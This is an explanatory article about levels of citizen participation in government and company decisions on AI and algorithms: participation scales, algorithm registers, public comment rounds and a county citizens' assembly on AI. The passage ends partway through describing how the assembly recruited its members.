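# Citizen participation in decisions about algorithms and technology: from informing and consulting to citizen control

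## What are the levels of citizen participation in technology decisions?

Citizen participation in technology decisions means that people outside government and industry take part in choosing which technologies an institution builds, buys, permits or gives up, and on what terms. The institution may be a city buying software to sort benefit claims, or a company deciding how its chatbot should behave. Some AI companies have hired staff to design and run participation processes, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023).

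Public involvement ranges from a notice on a website to a binding vote, and two scales divide that range into levels: the participation ladder, published in 1969 by the American policy adviser Sherry Arnstein, and the spectrum of the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), whose members are professionals who run participation processes. Both measure how much say the public gets, but they differ on how little still counts as participation. Data & Society's policy brief *Democratizing AI* (2023) defines participation as influence over a system's design and deployment, "including decision-making power", for the people it is most likely to affect, while many agencies also use the word for mass mailings.

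### The decisions and the formats

A public agency decides whether to build or buy a technology, how to design it, what rules govern its use, who oversees it, and when to withdraw it. The agency can open one of these decisions to the public and keep the rest closed. In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) catalogued 131 AI projects that had a documented way for affected people to influence decisions, and recorded the stages at which they did so. People participated in problem formulation in 85 projects, governance in 72, design in 24, model training in 16, and model development in 9.

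The commissioning body is the government, agency or company that sets up a process and receives its results. It usually also writes the remit, which consists of the question for participants and the limits on what they may recommend. If the question is how the county should use a tool, it has already been decided that the county will have one.

Several common formats are mini-publics. Organisers choose the members of a mini-public by lot (sortition) to resemble a population. The members learn about an issue, discuss it and report a judgement.

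- Public comment: an agency publishes a proposal and anyone may respond before a deadline. US federal agencies have had to offer this on proposed rules since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, as Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, recount.
- Survey: researchers put fixed questions to a sample of people, who answer alone and usually without preparation.
- Citizens' jury: a small mini-public, often one or two dozen people, hears witnesses for a few days and answers a specific question.
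- Citizens' assembly: a larger mini-public, usually several dozen people or more, meets over several days and writes recommendations.
- Deliberative poll: the members of a mini-public answer the same survey before and after learning and discussion, and organisers often compare them with a control group. The result is a measured shift in opinion, with no joint report.
- Online opinion-mapping: people post short statements on a website and vote on each other's. Software then groups those who vote alike and picks out statements that draw support across the groups.
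- Oversight board: a standing body reviews how an institution uses a technology, with powers that run from advice to a veto.
- Referendum: the whole electorate votes on a question.

None of these processes belongs to a single level. Members of a citizens' assembly have a voice but no power if the council may set aside their report, and voters in a referendum make the final decision only where the law makes the result binding. Placing a process on either scale requires knowing who wrote its remit and who must follow its result.

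### Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) came out of a dispute over how much say residents should have in planning American cities. Under a federal programme called urban renewal, cities had been clearing poor neighbourhoods, many of them black. Two later federal programmes, Community Action and Model Cities, promised residents a part in planning what came next. The anti-poverty rules called for "maximum feasible participation" of the poor, which residents understood as a promise of power, though many city halls thought it only meant holding meetings. Arnstein, who had been the chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, sided with the residents and defined participation as "a categorical term for citizen power". She arranged it in eight rungs and described the result in the abstract as "designed to be provocative".

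The two lowest rungs are non-participation. In manipulation (1), officials put residents on advisory committees to "educate" them or engineer their support. Arnstein describes residents who sign a proposal for a neighbourhood service centre and learn only after the ribbon-cutting that it will refer them to the same agencies across town. In therapy (2), officials respond to a complaint as if the fault lay with the person complaining. A father in Pennsylvania told his local Community Action board that a hospital doctor had sent his sick baby home to die. The board invited him to child-care sessions and did not investigate the hospital.

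Rungs three to five are tokenism, where citizens can hear and speak but have no assurance that their views will count. In informing (3), information goes only from officials to citizens. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black representatives asked why four of six planned playgrounds were going to the white half of the neighbourhood. An official replied with a technical account of land costs, and the representatives gave in, although federal observers could see that fairer options existed. Consultation (4) adds surveys and hearings. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials called a mass meeting on a grant proposal that residents had not helped write and asked for a show of hands on each component, starting with whether anyone wanted a health clinic. One observer compared it to asking who favours motherhood. Placation (5) puts a few hand-picked residents on a board where others can outvote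 them, or lets a committee give unlimited advice while officials keep the right to judge whether it is feasible.

Citizen power begins with partnership (6), where citizens and officials share planning under rules that neither side can change alone. Philadelphia's residents refused to endorse a 400-page application they had never seen, and rewrote its section on participation. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, a right to review every plan before it reached the city council, and more than $20,000 a month to pay their own organisers and planners. In delegated power (7), citizens hold the dominant vote. Residents of New Haven's Hill neighbourhood won eleven of twenty-one board seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant. In citizen control (8), residents govern and manage the programme, and negotiate the terms on which outsiders may change it. No Model Cities programme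 reached that level, because federal law left final approval with the city council.

Of the first seventy-five Model Cities, about fifteen shared power with residents to any significant degree. Arnstein reports that in all but one of those, the city did so because residents angrily demanded it rather than on its own initiative. She concluded that, in general, people without power have had to take it from those who hold it.

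### The IAP2 spectrum

IAP2 (2018) sets out a spectrum of five levels of participation, each with a goal and a promise. Practitioners introduced the spectrum more than twenty years ago to help an agency choose a level and tell the public which one it had chosen.

- Inform: give people balanced, objective information about the problem and the options. The agency promises to keep them informed.
- Consult: obtain feedback on analysis, alternatives or decisions. The agency promises to listen, to acknowledge concerns and to report how the input influenced the decision.
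- Involve: work with the public throughout, so that staff understand and consider its concerns at every stage. The agency promises that the alternatives it develops will directly reflect those concerns, and that it will report back.
- Collaborate: partner with the public in every part of the decision, including the development of alternatives and the choice among them. The agency promises to adopt the public's advice "to the maximum extent possible".
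- Empower: place the final decision with the public. The promise is "We will implement what you decide."

Arnstein and IAP2 disagree most plainly about informing, the first level of IAP2's spectrum. Arnstein considers it tokenism when it is all that people get, while IAP2 considers it a legitimate goal. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement* takes a position between them. It says that informing gives the public no chance to participate but is the right thing to do when the public cannot influence the decision, provided the agency acts as an honest broker and does not try to persuade. IAP2's spectrum has no counterpart to Arnstein's manipulation and therapy. Landscape Partnership's *Spectrum of Public Participation* warns that the scale shows participation only at its most constructive and leaves out broken promises.

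The scales also disagree, less obviously, at the fourth level, "collaborate." The agency still makes the final decision, as the Fish and Wildlife Service spells out, so it also judges what "the maximum extent possible" is. Although "collaborate" sounds like Arnstein's partnership, this arrangement matches what Arnstein called placation, in which citizens advise without limit but officials judge whether the advice is feasible. The same process can therefore be one step from the top of one scale and count as tokenism on Arnstein's.

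IAP2 is revising its scale. Its survey of practitioners, IAP2 (2026), closed in June, and a working group submitted final recommendations in late July, according to *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (2026), a post from the consultancy JPW Communications by someone who took part in the discussions. Under the proposal, informing, which is a rung on Arnstein's ladder, would stop being a level and become an activity that supports all the others, on the ground that one-way communication gives nobody influence. The remaining four levels would become "providing input", "exploring together", "designing together" and "delegating authority". IAP2 had not adopted the changes when the post appeared.

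### One decision at every level

Suppose a county is considering an AI tool for its emergency-call centre. The software transcribes each call in real time and suggests questions for the operator to ask and a likely category for the call, such as a possible cardiac arrest. The operator may ignore these suggestions. Residents want to know whether the tool works with strong accents and bad lines, what happens to the recordings, and whether operators will start to trust it more than what they hear. The table applies the definitions on both scales to this example.

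| Level | Who sets the question | Who sees the evidence | Who decides | If officials and residents disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation, therapy (Arnstein) | The county, after choosing the tool | A hand-picked committee sees the vendor's slides | The county | Staff explain to residents why they are wrong to worry |
| Inform (both scales) | The county | Residents read a summary by county staff | The county | Residents have no channel for saying so |
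| Consult (both scales) | The county | Residents read the proposal and send comments | The county | Officials go ahead; under IAP2's promise they also report what the comments changed |
| Placation (Arnstein) | The county | Two residents on a nine-seat panel see what staff bring to it | The county, on the panel's advice | The other seven outvote them, or officials call the advice unworkable |
| Involve (IAP2) | The county, which adjusts it as concerns come in | Residents see trial results at several workshops | The county | Officials may overrule residents, but show where their concerns entered the options |
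| Collaborate (IAP2) | The county and residents together | Both work from the same trial data | The county | Officials follow the joint recommendation as far as they judge possible |
| Partnership (Arnstein) | The county and residents, under agreed rules | Both, and residents hire their own technician | A joint board | Neither side can act alone, so they bargain |
| Delegated power (Arnstein) | A board with a resident majority | The board and its own staff | The board | Officials have to open negotiations |
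| Empower (IAP2), citizen control (Arnstein) | Residents | Residents and advisers they choose | Residents, by binding vote or through a board that answers to them | The county carries out the decision |

The fourth column hardly changes for the first six rows. The levels up to and including "collaborate" improve timing, access to evidence and the duty to explain, which can matter a good deal. A resident who sees the transcription error rates for different accents before the county signs a contract can ask for a better trial, rather than only complain afterwards. But a county that has made up its mind can keep every promise in the first four IAP2 levels and still buy the tool over unanimous opposition.

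The Fish and Wildlife Service notes that federal agencies are generally not permitted to delegate their decision authority, so empowering, the last row of the table, is often not an option. A county in a similar position could promise in advance to adopt whatever the residents decide. The residents would then depend on the county to keep its promise, much as the Model Cities boards depended on their city councils.

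The county could also use different levels of participation for different decisions. It might let a resident board decide how long to keep recordings, consult residents on the rules for operators, and only inform them that it has bought the software. The phrase "a partnership with the community" would accurately describe only the first of these decisions.

### Where scholars place AI practice

In *Power and Public Participation in AI*, Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) used Arnstein's ladder to sort recent research on participatory approaches to AI development. In most of that work, developers inform or consult participants but seldom form partnerships with them or delegate control to them. Corbett et al. also found that papers often leave unclear how much power participants had, so the rung assigned to a vague paper depends on who reads it.

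A second review from the same year had similar findings. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) analysed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory and drew on interviews with 12 of the researchers behind them. Most projects asked people for input on particular details of implementation but left the main design decisions to the developers. The interviewees often wanted to hand over more of these decisions but ran short of time and money. Some projects resorted to using a person or an algorithm as a proxy for the people affected.

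Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Right to AI*, place usual AI practice at informing or consultation "at best", a judgement they take from earlier work rather than from a count of their own. They propose a shorter ladder with four tiers: consumer-based, where people use AI services and perhaps fill in a feedback form; private organisation-led, where a company takes in some public input; government-controlled, where the state sets rules and may consult; and citizen-controlled, where bodies such as data trusts and citizens' assemblies hold considerable authority. The two middle tiers are defined by whether a firm or a state is in charge, not by how much power citizens have. A company that bound itself to an assembly's verdict would therefore sit a tier below a ministry that ran a comment round, even though the company would give people more say.

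Mushkani's atlas of 131 projects includes 39 community-led initiatives, 26 co-design projects, 22 cases of participatory governance and only 6 public consultations. The atlas includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and Mushkani warns against reading the counts as estimates of how common each type is. They do show that some projects give people real influence. The 2023 reviews are better evidence of what is typical, though they cover published research and not what county purchasing offices do.

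### Objections to the ladder

Practitioners most readily complain that a ladder implies one should climb it. Delib's *Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation*, a page by a company that sells consultation software, argues that good involvement depends on the decision at hand, that informing people can be essential and is then "not tokenism at all", and that citizen control is sometimes entirely the wrong method. A resident vote on which cardiac-arrest protocol the emergency software should follow would be an example. Mushkani and colleagues also report critics' concerns that citizen bodies may lack expertise, fragment regulation or amplify parochial biases.

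Part of this misreads Arnstein, who wrote that informing "can be the most important first step toward legitimate citizen participation" and called consultation a legitimate step too. She considered them tokenism only when officials offer nothing further. Delib's defence of consultation depends on nearly the same condition, that officials then take the opinions into account. Arnstein also listed the arguments against community control: it supports separatism, splits up public services, costs more, lets opportunists take advantage, conflicts with professional standards, and may hand people a programme with too little money to succeed. She thought all of them should be taken seriously. For fields such as healthcare and aviation, Mushkani and colleagues propose that communities set the values and objectives while specialists handle the technical parameters.

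The objection is partly right. An author who defines participation as power, and calls the lower rungs a "sham" when they stand alone, does think that higher rungs are better for people who have long lost out in decisions. Others can use the rungs to report how much power citizens hold without sharing that view. Most of the AI scholars use them partly to report and partly to argue that higher is better.

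Critics also argue that power is only one dimension of participation. The political scientist Archon Fung distinguishes who participates, how they deliberate and what authority they hold, and Arnstein's ladder covers only the last of these. Delgado and colleagues consider the degree of power alongside why participation is needed, what is open to discussion, who is involved and what form participation takes. Practitioners who contributed to IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution* (2025) wanted their own scale to be a circle or a gradient instead of a straight line, with stronger promises to the public. Arnstein had already conceded that real programmes might need 150 rungs with less distinct boundaries.

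The best defence of the ladder's single dimension, how much power citizens have, is that institutions have the most reason to blur it. An agency can report high attendance, a diverse group and long discussions even if it signed the contract a month before the meetings. But the ladder should be used alongside a second question about which decisions are open to citizens. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether citizens control the purchase of a system or only how long its recordings are kept.

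The ladder also doesn't show who takes part or how much they know. A self-selected group of enthusiasts with citizen control would be on the top rung. In her essay, Arnstein named knowledge and representativeness among the roadblocks that her typology left out. She cited a 1968 federal staff study which found that the residents involved in most Model Cities programmes were mainly upwardly mobile working-class people, unlikely to speak for the unemployed, the young or the poorest. She also described surveys in which poor mothers asked for playgrounds, most of them without knowing that they could have asked for free health insurance. She thought partnership worked best where residents answered to an organised community and could hire and fire their own technicians.

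In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) propose a ladder with three rungs, each requiring the ones below it: being informed, consenting, and having agency, meaning the capacity to shape the outcome. They developed it alongside interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and it is not a tested measure. Their ladder separates two failures that the original does not distinguish. Residents may have agency without information if they vote on the emergency software without seeing its error rates, or information without agency if they study the error rates and the county then ignores them.

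In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) object mainly to how Arnstein's ladder was later used. They argue that technology designers turned a political document into a rubric and dropped its argument that communities need authority of their own, independent of the institution. From 22 documents on three American cases, they conclude that agencies record participation in categories such as attendance and coded feedback, which filter out the demand not to deploy a system at all. If the county's comment form sorts replies under accuracy, privacy and cost, it has no category for "do not buy it". They add that the literature, including Arnstein, assumes a state that answers to its citizens, whereas some communities know the state chiefly through surveillance and discipline, and a record of consulting them can make it look as if they consented to harm. That last criticism seems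 unfair to Arnstein, whose account of rubber-stamp committees describes much the same thing, but it fits an agency that picks "consult" from a chart and treats that as enough.

### Three reasons to involve the public

Advocates justify participation by rights, by better decisions and by acceptance, and the three do not call for the same level.

The argument from rights is that people affected by a decision "have a right to be involved" in making it, in the words of the core values printed with IAP2's *Spectrum of Public Participation*. On this view, participation is justified even if it brings no other benefit. Mushkani and colleagues take the argument furthest for AI, claiming a collective right to shape a system's objectives, data practices and acceptable risks, well beyond an individual's right to an explanation of one decision. Such a right supports the higher rungs of the ladder, because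 a county cannot satisfy it just by listening to people.

One argument for participation is that it leads to better decisions, because residents know things officials do not. In Denver, Model Cities planners assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education classes. Residents pointed out that the shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to create credit institutions instead. Arnstein gives this example in her discussion of consultation, the fourth rung of her ladder, so by her own evidence consultation can be enough to improve a plan when officials are willing to learn. In the emergency-call centre, the operators and the callers whom the software mishears would have that sort of knowledge.

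Institutions themselves are drawn to participation mostly because it can win acceptance for their decisions. The Fish and Wildlife Service advises that successful collaboration can produce decisions that have broad support and are easier to carry out. Researchers call the underlying attitude perceived legitimacy, meaning how far people think officials made a decision fairly and will accept it even when it goes against them. Delgado and colleagues note that the "better outcome" participation is meant to deliver may be the designers' own legitimacy or profit, which can conflict with what participants need. An agency that wants only acceptance has no reason to go further up the ladder once people stop objecting. The urban-renewal officials who filled their advisory committees with agreeable citizens also wanted acceptance.

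## What do informing and consulting the public achieve?

A government can inform people about an algorithm by listing it in a public register, notifying those whose cases it affects, or publishing an assessment of the harm it could do.

### Algorithm registers

A register is a website where public bodies describe their algorithms, one entry per system, under fixed headings such as name, purpose and responsible department. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to open one. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI somewhere in government. Only three required agencies to list their uses, and another ten kept lists that agencies could choose to contribute to.

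The Dutch national Algorithm Register, which opened in 2022, is one of the largest. Its official goals include more trust in government and a stronger position for citizens. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI. They named 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the register. The register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows that entries, including algorithms that are not AI, rose from 675 in January 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026. Officials class 41 of these as high-risk AI systems.

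Nobody knows what share of all Dutch government algorithms that is. Das and Guha compared the register with Public Sector Tech Watch, a separate European collection that holds 168 Dutch records, and could match only nine of them. Differences in naming may have hidden other matches. Coverage also varies by city. Amsterdam has published 69 entries and Rotterdam 28, while Maastricht has joined the register but published none. A resident of Maastricht can't tell from this whether the city uses no algorithms or just hasn't listed them yet.

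Dutch law does not require public bodies to register their algorithms. The interior ministry told parliament in its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) that it did not yet see a case for a legal duty, and relied on promises from departments and on audits. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) describes one of those audits, published in October 2026, in which the central government audit service checked 37 entries from ten national bodies. Staff had nearly always filled in the administrative fields properly, but they had listed almost only advantages under trade-offs and had left the field for impact assessments empty in two thirds of entries. An outsider could not follow a third of the entries. Five of the ten bodies had no procedure for registering software they had bought, so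 a purchase like the county's emergency-call tool could easily go unlisted.

Other governments have similar gaps. Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, read every entry and found that 86% of the systems are for internal use by staff. About a quarter of entries do not specify what data the system uses, and few explain how staff learn to interpret its output or recognise its mistakes. According to Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026), New York State narrowed its reporting duty in June 2026 from "state entities" to "state agencies" without clarifying whether that still covers bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority.

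Some registers omit information because the form that agencies fill in has no field for it. Das and Guha compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorted the fields into 23 types. Every register named the system and the organisation responsible. Only the American one had a field for how to appeal, and only the American and Dutch ones had a field for risks. The American register included 21 of the 23 types but had the least complete records. Agencies filled in 55% of the available fields on average and often skipped the one on appeals. Argentina filled in every field, but its form had only five. A resident therefore learns little from either the length of a form or its completion rate alone.

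Evidence on who uses registers is thinner. The Dutch ministry wrote that its register is meant mainly for citizens but increasingly serves other authorities, supervisors and researchers. None of these studies counted visitors. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) looks most closely at readers. The team studied one Dutch city's register with eight people: four city staff, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman and two advisers from civil society groups. The study focused on the entry for Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and gives caseworkers a recommendation. The team drew a map of the system, mostly from what the register disclosed, and asked six of the participants to add what was missing.

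The civil society advisers could not tell what type of algorithm Avola was, how the city handled complaints, or whether its risk assessments applied to the version now in use. One of the ombudsman's researchers said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". Only eight people took part, none of them as a welfare applicant. But all of them deal with public services or digital rights in their work, so an applicant is unlikely to understand more than they did.

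Registers seem to do more for the institutions that fill them in than for residents. De Troya and colleagues cite earlier research that found a "disciplinary effect", in which having to write an entry makes an organisation take stock of its algorithms and check that someone has considered the risks. Critics, including Rotterdam's own auditors, have suggested writing registers for watchdogs and supervisory bodies, which can act on technical detail, and no longer expecting residents to read them. That is probably realistic, but it gives up much of the official goal of strengthening the citizen's position.

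### Notices and impact assessments

A register only helps people who look for it, whereas a notice goes to the person concerned, for instance as a line in a decision letter explaining that software helped assess the application. European data protection law requires organisations to tell people about fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A tool like Avola can fall outside that duty because a caseworker formally decides. This gap matters most to people on benefits. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, found in *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in city counsels* (2025) that municipalities often apply their most complex and invasive algorithms to vulnerable groups, including people who receive financial assistance.

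In an impact assessment, an agency answers a questionnaire about whom a system could harm and what safeguards exist, usually before deploying it. Canada has required one for federal automated decision systems since 2019. The Dutch city had completed two for Avola, one on data protection and one on fundamental rights. Its register listed each only as "Yes", with no information about who carried it out or what the findings were.

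De Troya and colleagues describe what this could mean for an applicant whom Avola wrongly marks as ineligible because a government database is out of date. The caseworker trusts the software and refuses the benefit. The applicant's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city does not track error rates, so staff may treat each complaint as a one-off and never notice a pattern. The applicant then turns to the ombudsman, who asks for the fundamental rights assessment and learns that the city ran "legal tests" on the software, but not what they were. A lawsuit would need evidence of errors, but city staff had written that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

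This scenario is constructed, and the researchers, who were allowed to read the full assessment, found no evidence in it of rights violations. But the scenario shows where information would help. A notice would let the applicant know there is something to contest, and the ombudsman could use a published error rate to contest it, but the register entry supplied neither.

### How a comment round works

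Consultation lets the public respond, for instance through public comment. An agency usually invites comments on a draft policy, a discussion paper or a list of questions, and many agencies post the submissions online. Staff read them, sort them by topic and brief the officials in charge. The agency then publishes its decision, sometimes with an account of what it heard and what it changed.

Aaronson and Moreno followed three such rounds on AI from the call to the reply. They chose Australia, the United States and Colombia because the three governments publish the comments they receive, lie in different regions, and had not featured together in their earlier work. They listed the respondents in each round, grouped them by how they described themselves, and asked five questions of each government:

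1. How and when did it engage with its citizens?
2. What materials did it provide so that people could give informed advice?
3. Did it try to make sure that a broad cross-section of people knew about the call and could comment?
4. Who took part?
5. Did it provide evidence that it had used the feedback?

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI adoption |
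| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 510, of which 447 public | 326 | 73 |
| Respondents | 161 individuals, 106 firms, 66 research bodies, 65 non-profits, 30 trade associations, 19 others | 241 individuals, 30 firms, 25 research bodies, 17 non-profits, 9 trade associations, 4 others | 42 from academia, 18 private sector, 8 public sector, 3 civil society, 2 others |
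| Background material | Discussion paper, overview, further reading | Definitions, legal background, 9 questions with 52 sub-questions | Draft roadmap, not attached to the call |
| Outreach | Website, 11 roundtables, an online town hall | Official notice, speeches at Washington think tanks | Ministry website and social media |
| Published result | Interim response, January 2024 | Report to the White House, July 2024 | Final roadmap, 12 February 2024 |

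That is roughly one submission for every 50,000 Australians, 700,000 Colombians or 1 million Americans. The Colombian ministry released its draft two days before the call opened, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The social media post that Aaronson and Moreno traced went up five days before the deadline. The American agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, accepted comments by post and telephone as well as online, but it asked so many questions that most people answered only a few.

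Australia made the most effort. Its roundtables and town hall drew 549 attendances, more than the number of written submissions, though the government did not disclose who attended. During the consultation, the public inquiry into Robodebt released its final report on the scheme, which had unlawfully used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made Australians more willing to comment.

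The governments differed more in how they responded to comments than in how they sought them. Six days before the American comment period closed, the head of the agency said in a speech that it had "listened to concerns", without saying which. The agency mentioned in its final report that it had sought comments but did not show how they had influenced the report. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the comment deadline, with the draft's structure and content intact and no changes marked. The ministry later told Aaronson and Moreno by email that its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, a claim that nobody outside the ministry can check.

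Australia's interim response matched concerns to actions and answered points from specific submissions, including those from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and one anonymous individual. In response to calls for specialist oversight, the government set up a temporary expert group, which ran until September 2024, and promised to explore a permanent one.

Aaronson and Moreno placed the three countries on the IAP2 spectrum after adding two steps, acknowledging comments and being responsive to them, between "consult" and "involve". They credited all three governments with informing, consulting and acknowledging, but none with responsiveness or anything higher. This rating seems harsh on Australia, which gave reasons and at least one concrete result, an expert group, although the government might have created it anyway. The rating may be generous to the other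 two, which did not even keep the "consult" promise to report what the input changed.

### Who answers, and who answers back

People who respond to a call for comment have heard about it, have time to write and care enough to do so, which creates self-selection bias. A trade association pays staff to watch for such calls, while a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm probably never learns that one is open. The American round also seems to have drawn a self-selected group, even though three quarters of its comments came from individuals. It concerned a dispute among people who build and use AI models, and Aaronson and Moreno found that the anonymous commenters, a third of the individuals, strongly favoured open models.

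Receiving more comments does not make them more representative of the public. Suppose that 20% of residents in a county of a million people object to the emergency-call software, and that one in 1,000 objectors sends a comment, compared with one in 10,000 other residents. The county receives 200 objections and 80 other comments, so 71% of the comments are objections. If better publicity makes everyone ten times as likely to write, the county receives 2,800 comments, and 71% of them are still objections.

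The other weakness is that governments rarely tell people what became of their comments. Without a reply, commenters cannot tell whether an agency considered and rejected their argument or never read it, and they have less reason to comment again. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that on average only 32% of people in member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. They recommend advertising calls for comment through trusted public figures, holding regular online town halls and giving people a permanent contact point that shows how officials responded.

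### Mass comments and AI-written comments

In February 2025, the White House science office invited comments on a national AI Action Plan. By mid-March it had received more than 10,000, about thirty times as many as in the earlier round on open models. The administration published the plan in July without explaining how the comments had shaped it. As before, the office had no legal duty to respond to the comments.

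Large numbers of comments are also easy to fake. When the US Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Companies working for the broadband industry had submitted millions of comments supporting the repeal in the names of real people without their consent, and one college student had used software to submit over 7 million against it.

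Those campaigns used stock phrases and stolen or invented names, which investigators could trace. Language models removed the need for stock phrases. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, Weiss (2019) used a model that was primitive by today's standards to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. The government website accepted them all, and they made up more than half of the comments in that round before Weiss withdrew them. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance.

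An agency now learns very little by counting comments for and against a proposal. It learns more by reading them for reasons and evidence, since a sound argument about error rates is sound whether a person or a machine wrote it, but staff still have to find that argument among the other comments. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that agencies use language models for this work, and that commenters use them to help read technical documents. However, a model that sorts comments by common theme could hide an unusual comment that matters.

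### The case for comment rounds

A comment round works better as a check for mistakes in a draft than as an opinion poll, which is how much of the criticism judges it. Self-selection helps with finding mistakes. In Colombia, 79.5% of respondents claimed expertise in education, research and innovation, so they were quite a good panel of reviewers, though a poor sample of Colombians. If the county's proposal wrongly assumes that the software can transcribe calls from moving cars, a single audio engineer can point out the error, and a random sample of residents might not include one.

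Comment rounds are also cheap, and anyone who hears of them can respond. That includes people with unpopular views or rare disabilities, who would probably be missing from a citizens' assembly because it admits only a small group chosen by lottery.

In some countries, public comments also have legal force. American courts can set aside a regulation if the agency ignored significant comments on it. In 2024 the Supreme Court put a federal air pollution plan on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer commenters who asked whether the plan's emission limits would still make sense if some of the states it covered dropped out. One unanswered technical objection like this can have more effect than thousands of comments expressing support or dismay. But this protection applies only to binding rules. The American consultations on open models and on the AI Action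 Plan led to a report and a strategy, so the agencies could lawfully leave every comment unanswered.

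## How does a citizens' assembly on AI work, from invitation to recommendations?

Unlike in a comment round, the organisers of a citizens' assembly choose who takes part, pay them, and give them several days of evidence and discussion before asking what they think. In spring 2026, Snohomish County, which lies north of Seattle and has about 870,000 residents, held one on how its own government should use AI. At that point it was the largest place in the United States to have tried the format, which Americans usually call a civic assembly.

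### How the county came to hold one

Since 2021 two members of the county council, the Republican Nate Nehring and the Democrat Jared Mead, had been running a project to get people from different parties talking to each other. The Everett Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) recounts that a university centre recommended them to Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, which was looking for places to hold civic assemblies. The council approved the plan 3–1 in July 2025, and five foundations gave money for it.

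The organisers usually trace the assembly to press coverage. In August 2025 two public broadcasters, KNKX and Cascade PBS, published a series based on thousands of pages of chat logs from nearby city governments. Staff in Everett and Bellingham had used ChatGPT to draft speeches, policy documents and replies to residents. The Everett Herald's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* describes how an assistant had it write a letter for Bellingham's mayor supporting a coordinator post at the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, Sanford (2026) quotes Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, as saying the reporting "kicked off this civic assembly on this particular issue".

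But the council had voted a month before the series appeared, so the reporting more likely determined the topic of an assembly the county already planned to hold. Nehring and Mead proposed AI after noting the coverage, and Nehring also liked that the topic was urgent but not yet very partisan. The county therefore seems to have chosen to hold an assembly first and then looked for a question that suited one.

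### The remit and the dispute over data centres

The assembly's question, according to the organisers' announcement (National Civic League, *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*), was how the county "should use AI to make services more effective and efficient". This wording assumes that the county will use AI and names efficiency as the purpose. Some members arrived wanting no AI at all. One of them, Hillary Moralez, had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but concluded during the process that this was "completely not an option".

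Members did partly reopen the question of whether to use AI. The only recommendation to win every vote was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, after weighing the scale of the problem and the tool's accuracy and accountability. A council that followed this recommendation would have to consider whether to use AI at all whenever it looked at a new tool.

They had less success with the environment. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school and came because she was "very against AI", complained that facilitators were dismissive of environmental concerns and kept steering people back to the subject. Youngblood replied that the facilitators had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on the remit and on what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others then wrote a list of environmental recommendations on their own time. KNKX's *Snohomish County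 looks to its residents for AI policy* reports that the facilitators agreed, after some back-and-forth, to attach the list to the final report as a separate appendix. One exercise did deal with data centres, and some of the recommendations that passed concerned environmental impact, but Rhodes objected to how little time the environment got.

The argument about what the county controls looks weak in hindsight. On 24 June, less than three weeks after the assembly's last session, the county stopped accepting applications for new or expanded data centres in its unincorporated areas for six months. Snohomish County Council's *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026* cites the centres' demand for land, energy and cooling water. The ordinance shows that the county had power over data centres, but it is not evidence that the assembly had any influence, because it does not mention the assembly and the council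 passed it before members had presented their report. Data centres fell outside the discussion because the assembly's question, chosen before the members arrived, was about AI that the county uses.

A narrow remit keeps the task manageable. Twenty-nine people with six days can write usable rules for county departments, but they probably can't also settle energy policy. The commissioning body can still let members propose a change to the question after the first weekend, or set aside a session for topics the question left out. In Snohomish County, members who wanted this had to give up their free time and bargain for it.

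### Forty invited, twenty-nine at the end

Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to random addresses in the county and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Software then drew a group from those who replied that matched the county on characteristics such as age, gender, race and place of residence.

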